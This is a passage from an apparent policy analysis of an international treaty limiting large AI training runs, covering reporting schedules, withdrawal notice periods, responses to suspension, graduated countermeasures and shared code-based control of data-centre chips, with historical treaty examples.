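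| Reporting rule | Longest wait for a report | Days left | Days left if one report is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, due within three months | 120 days | −60 | −90 |
| Monthly, due within 30 days | 60 days | 0 | −30 |
| Every two weeks, due within a week | 21 days | 39 | 25 |
| Weekly, due within three days | 10 days | 50 | 43 |

On these assumptions, reports every two weeks would be enough. If construction took only 90 days, reports on that schedule would come five days too late after one missed report, so the parties would need weekly reports. The calculation holds only if the reports are truthful, so the parties would still need inspections to check them.

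Daily reports would reveal a large run by a state that already has the chips in place, but they would leave little time to stop it. At the chip speed given in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about eleven days, which leaves little more than a week to respond. For existing data centres, a treaty would have to require approval before each large run.

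The notice period can be calculated from the same figures. A departing state must observe the limit until its notice ends, but it may be able to build and prepare in the meantime. The others would need 60 days to decide what to do and up to 120 to build a comparable data centre, so the notice period should be about 180 days. That is roughly six months, which is a common period. Koremenos and Nau found that most withdrawal clauses with a notice period set it at six or twelve months.

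Six months is too long for a member that wants to leave because an outsider is catching up, and Finke recommends four months for this reason. No single period protects both the state that leaves and the states that stay. The treaty could set six months as the normal period and allow a shorter one when the parties' monitoring body confirms that an outsider is building. A government that wanted to leave quickly would then have a motive to exaggerate the outsider's activity.

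### Why notice does not stop a suspension

Notice periods can give a country time to change its mind. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. The country rejoined under the next president after only 107 days outside the agreement, according to Huikuri and Shim. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice in March 2017.

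Both governments had followed the exit clause and waited. A state can avoid that wait by suspending a treaty with immediate effect, as Russia, India and Ukraine did.

In the example, a suspension would cut the notice from 180 days to none, and the reports would probably stop the same day. The suspending state could immediately begin a forbidden run with the chips it had. The other states would still need 60 days to agree on a response, and another 120 if they had to build. A longer notice period would not help them, because the suspending state would not observe it either.

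Drafters could provide that any suspension outside the escape clause counts as notice of withdrawal. Duties triggered by that notice, such as the surrender of chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would then apply even to a state that claimed only to be pausing. A government that was ignoring the limit would probably ignore these duties too. The rule would still help the other parties, because they could prepare their response without first arguing about whether the state had left.

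### Graduated responses

The general law of treaties is slow here too, since the Vienna Convention normally allows three months for objections. An AI treaty could replace this with its own timetable, for example:

- Two days after a missed report, the monitoring body asks for an explanation.
- After a week, the other parties may withhold the same kind of data.
- After two weeks, they may demand an inspection at short notice.
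- After three weeks, or at once if a party refuses the inspection, they may suspend the training limit.

Each measure would end when the violating party complied again. Because all parties had agreed to the measures in advance, the violator could not easily call them unlawful.

The United States improvised something similar under New START, but the last three of its four countermeasures did not take effect until 100 days after Putin's speech. In the timing example, the suspending state would have nearly finished its data centre by then. An agreed timetable would have been faster, but it might not have changed the result. Russia did not return to compliance, evidently because losing American data mattered less to it than its dispute over Ukraine.

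The steps also require both sides to have something comparable to withhold. India had little need for Pakistan's river data because it is upstream. The United States and China are more evenly matched, but for them the last step is the unrestricted race the treaty was meant to prevent. A party might doubt that its rival would take that step, and could miss reports or obstruct inspectors, though not often enough to trigger it.

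### Shared control of chips

The terms described so far depend on governments keeping their promises, or on others reacting when they do not. Shared control would use hardware to enforce part of the limit. The chips in large data centres would run a training job only with a code from each party, and the codes would expire after two weeks. Running existing models would not require a code, so hospitals and banks could keep using them during a dispute.

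Finke hopes for such a system but does not assume it will exist. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and later develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips to reduce the need for inspections.

Locks on a state's chips would change what it gains by suspending the treaty, because the chips would stop accepting training jobs within two weeks. The state would then have to break the locks or find other chips. Either would cause a delay, which a notice period cannot guarantee.

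None of the six treaties had controls like these. The nearest equivalent is the seals and cameras the IAEA installed in North Korea. They could reveal tampering but could not stop the government from openly removing them in 2002. Locks on chips would have to withstand that kind of open attack.

The Danube project is a closer test of shared control. Hungary could stop the joint system by not finishing its part, but Czechoslovakia worked around this in less than a year by building another dam upstream. Similarly, a state with locked chips could try to get unlocked ones, perhaps by smuggling them or making its own.

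Either party could also misuse its key in an unrelated dispute by blocking training jobs that the treaty allowed. The bar on linkage would forbid this, but the other side's developers would be idle until the tribunal ruled. A third party could hold spare codes and release them on the tribunal's order, if both governments trusted it not to release them otherwise.
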